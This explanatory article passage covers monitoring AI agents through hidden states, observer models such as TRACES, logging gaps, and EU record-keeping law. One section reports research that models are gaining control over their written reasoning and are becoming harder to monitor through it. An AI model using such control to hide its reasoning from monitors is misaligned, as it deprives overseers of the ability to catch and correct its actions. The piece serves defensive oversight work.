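Operators who run open models rarely store hidden states. Mammen and colleagues explain that fast serving software discards them as soon as the model has produced each token, to save memory bandwidth. Storing them would also take a lot of space. At two bytes per number, one final-layer state from Qwen-14B takes about 10 kilobytes, so a run of 20,000 tokens would need about 200 megabytes for a single layer, compared with less than a tenth of a megabyte for the run's text.

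If the operator still has the model, the text of a run is enough to recover the agent's hidden states. Ruan and colleagues did this by teacher forcing, in which the model processes the recorded tokens in a single pass instead of choosing new ones. A token's hidden state depends only on the model's weights and the text up to that point, so the pass reproduces the states from the original run, apart from small numerical differences. The same pass also recovers the log-probabilities.

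Replay works only with the exact text the model received. If a tool returned 5,000 lines and the scaffold passed on only the first 200, but the log contains all 5,000, the replayed model receives text the agent never did, and every later hidden state is wrong. The operator also needs the system prompt, the tool definitions and any reasoning that stayed in the model's context. The weights must be the same version too. The Qwen-14B in these tests was a compressed copy, and the uncompressed model would give different numbers. Mammen and colleagues had to exclude runs they couldn't replay faithfully.

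An operator who wants warnings during the run can read the hidden state without a replay, because it is already in the computer's memory when the agent finishes writing an action. ARP then needs about 330,000 multiplications, which take less than 0.05 milliseconds. With a closed model, only the provider can read the hidden state during the run or replay the run to recover it.

### Letting another model read the log

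An operator who uses a closed model can still feed the log to an open model and use the open model's hidden states. *TRACES* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) detects unsafe behaviour this way. A small observer model, either Qwen3-4B or Llama 3.1 8B, reads the run step by step. TRACES compares the observer's hidden state at each step with recurring patterns learned from training runs. A recurrent network tracks how the matches change and gives a risk score after every step.

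TRACES requires only one label per run for training. It learns to give safe runs low scores throughout. In unsafe runs, it learns to raise the score gradually, because the first few steps may contain no sign of danger.

The table compares three ways of using Qwen3-4B on ATBench, a set of agent runs with safety labels. The last column measures how well the scores separate unsafe runs from safe ones while they are still in progress, with 0.5 for the untrained judge that flags everything:

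| Use of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy on finished runs | Separation during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted to judge the run | 49.5% | 0.500 |
| Fine-tuned to judge the run (AgentDoG) | 77.0% | 0.588 |
| Hidden states read by TRACES | 83.0% | 0.822 |

The prompted model labelled almost every run unsafe, although its hidden states contained enough information to classify runs with 83% accuracy. A model's hidden states can therefore help detect unsafe runs even when its prompted labels are unreliable. At its chosen threshold, however, this version of TRACES flagged 47.5% of unsafe runs before they ended, fewer than the 54.5% flagged by AgentDoG with a Llama model.

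These labels mark unsafe behaviour, but an agent can fail at its task without doing anything unsafe. The safety benchmarks therefore can't show whether an observer's hidden states would reveal a wrong booking date as well as a dangerous command.

An observer's hidden states also can't supply all the information in the agent's own. Suppose an agent gives a town's population from memory. Its hidden states may differ depending on whether the figure was recalled or guessed. The observer has different weights and different knowledge, so its hidden states can reflect only its own estimate of how plausible the figure is. The observer may still be good at detecting when a tool result contradicts the agent's next message, because both are in the log.

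### When visible reasoning contains less

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the usual way of overseeing an agent, in which a second frontier model reviews the agent's actions and the text it writes while planning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in the technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make this oversight possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

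OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) helps explain the trend. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI measured how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning, and how well they can control what their written reasoning contains. Models that are better at predicting text before any further training also reason better without writing, as do models with certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI calls both measurements imperfect proxies, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

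This research is mainly about catching harmful behaviour. For ordinary failures, models' growing control over their reasoning may matter little, because an agent that misreads a refund policy has no reason to conceal the mistake. Their growing ability to reason without writing probably matters more. A weaker model might write "the fare is refundable because the customer has gold status", which a detector could compare with the policy. If a stronger model issued the refund without writing this down, the log would contain the wrong action but not the misreading behind it.

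Developers may be able to reverse some of this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. This stage uses no monitor or labels, so it doesn't tailor the reasoning to a particular monitor. It improved monitoring in all three tested models that researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, for instance by compressing their reasoning. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models that hadn't been altered in this way. However, only a company that trains the model can add this stage, and the tests didn't measure failure at agent tasks.

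### Gaps inside the log

A log can have the right fields and still be incomplete. OpenTelemetry lets developers shorten long messages, and storage systems have their own size limits. If the log keeps only the beginning of a long test report, a detector that looks for errors will miss one on the last line. Recording why the model stopped writing solves part of this problem, because "length" means the model hit its limit and "stop" means it finished normally.

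Logs can omit tool calls entirely. Application code often runs tools directly, and OpenTelemetry advises developers to manually log any calls that automatic instrumentation doesn't cover. Other tools run on remote servers, where the operator may see only the result. If the airline's update tool isn't logged, every successful change appears as a confirmation with no update before it. A silent failure looks the same, so a detector would flag successful runs as failures.

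Many scaffolds let the main agent delegate part of a task to a sub-agent, and the main log may contain only the sub-agent's final report. Suppose a sub-agent looks up a hotel's cancellation deadline, finds two pages that disagree, and reports 6 p.m. The main agent then treats 6 p.m. as a fact. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, argue that this happens whenever one component passes a decision to another without passing on the uncertainty behind it.

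The same loss occurs in a single tool call. An agent that is 51% sure of one order number and 49% sure of another writes the same call as an agent that is 99% sure of the first. Someone who reads the call later can judge whether the number looks right, but can't tell that the agent nearly chose a different one. The log-probabilities or hidden states might show this. Shi and colleagues found that passing on a signal of uncertainty reduced overconfidence in the receiving component for every model they tested. They propose attaching information from the sender's hidden states to each hand-off, which a detector could also record.

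The state of the database is usually the largest gap in what the observer sees, but an operator who owns the database can fill it with one query after the run. The query needs to run soon, because another employee or agent may change the same record.

### Privacy and record-keeping law

The fields that help detectors most are also the most likely to contain personal data. OpenTelemetry warns that messages, tool arguments and tool results may contain such data. For production systems with large or sensitive logs, it recommends storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and recording only a reference to it in the main log.

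Removing personal details protects customers but can also remove features. If the software replaces every order number with the word "ORDER", lookups of three different orders look like a loop. Giving each number its own code, such as ORDER-1 and ORDER-2, keeps the orders distinct. But both methods change the text, so replaying it will no longer reproduce the agent's original hidden states. An operator could instead calculate the features during the run, store those numbers and delete the text. This costs the operator less and is more private, but new features can't be calculated for that run later.

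Deleting runs early also wastes outcome labels that arrive late, such as customer complaints, because the runs they describe are no longer available for training.

As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). Companies that supply or use these systems will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise (Articles 19 and 26).

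These duties don't apply yet. The amending regulation, (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms the new date. The law firm VdA gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices.

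Most of the agents in these studies would probably fall outside these rules, since rebooking flights and repairing code are not on that list. An agent that screens job applicants would be covered. Even then, the Act covers events that help to identify risks and monitor the system in use, and it doesn't require log-probabilities or hidden states. A company could comply by logging only times, tool names and errors, and its detector then couldn't distinguish 7 March from 17 March.
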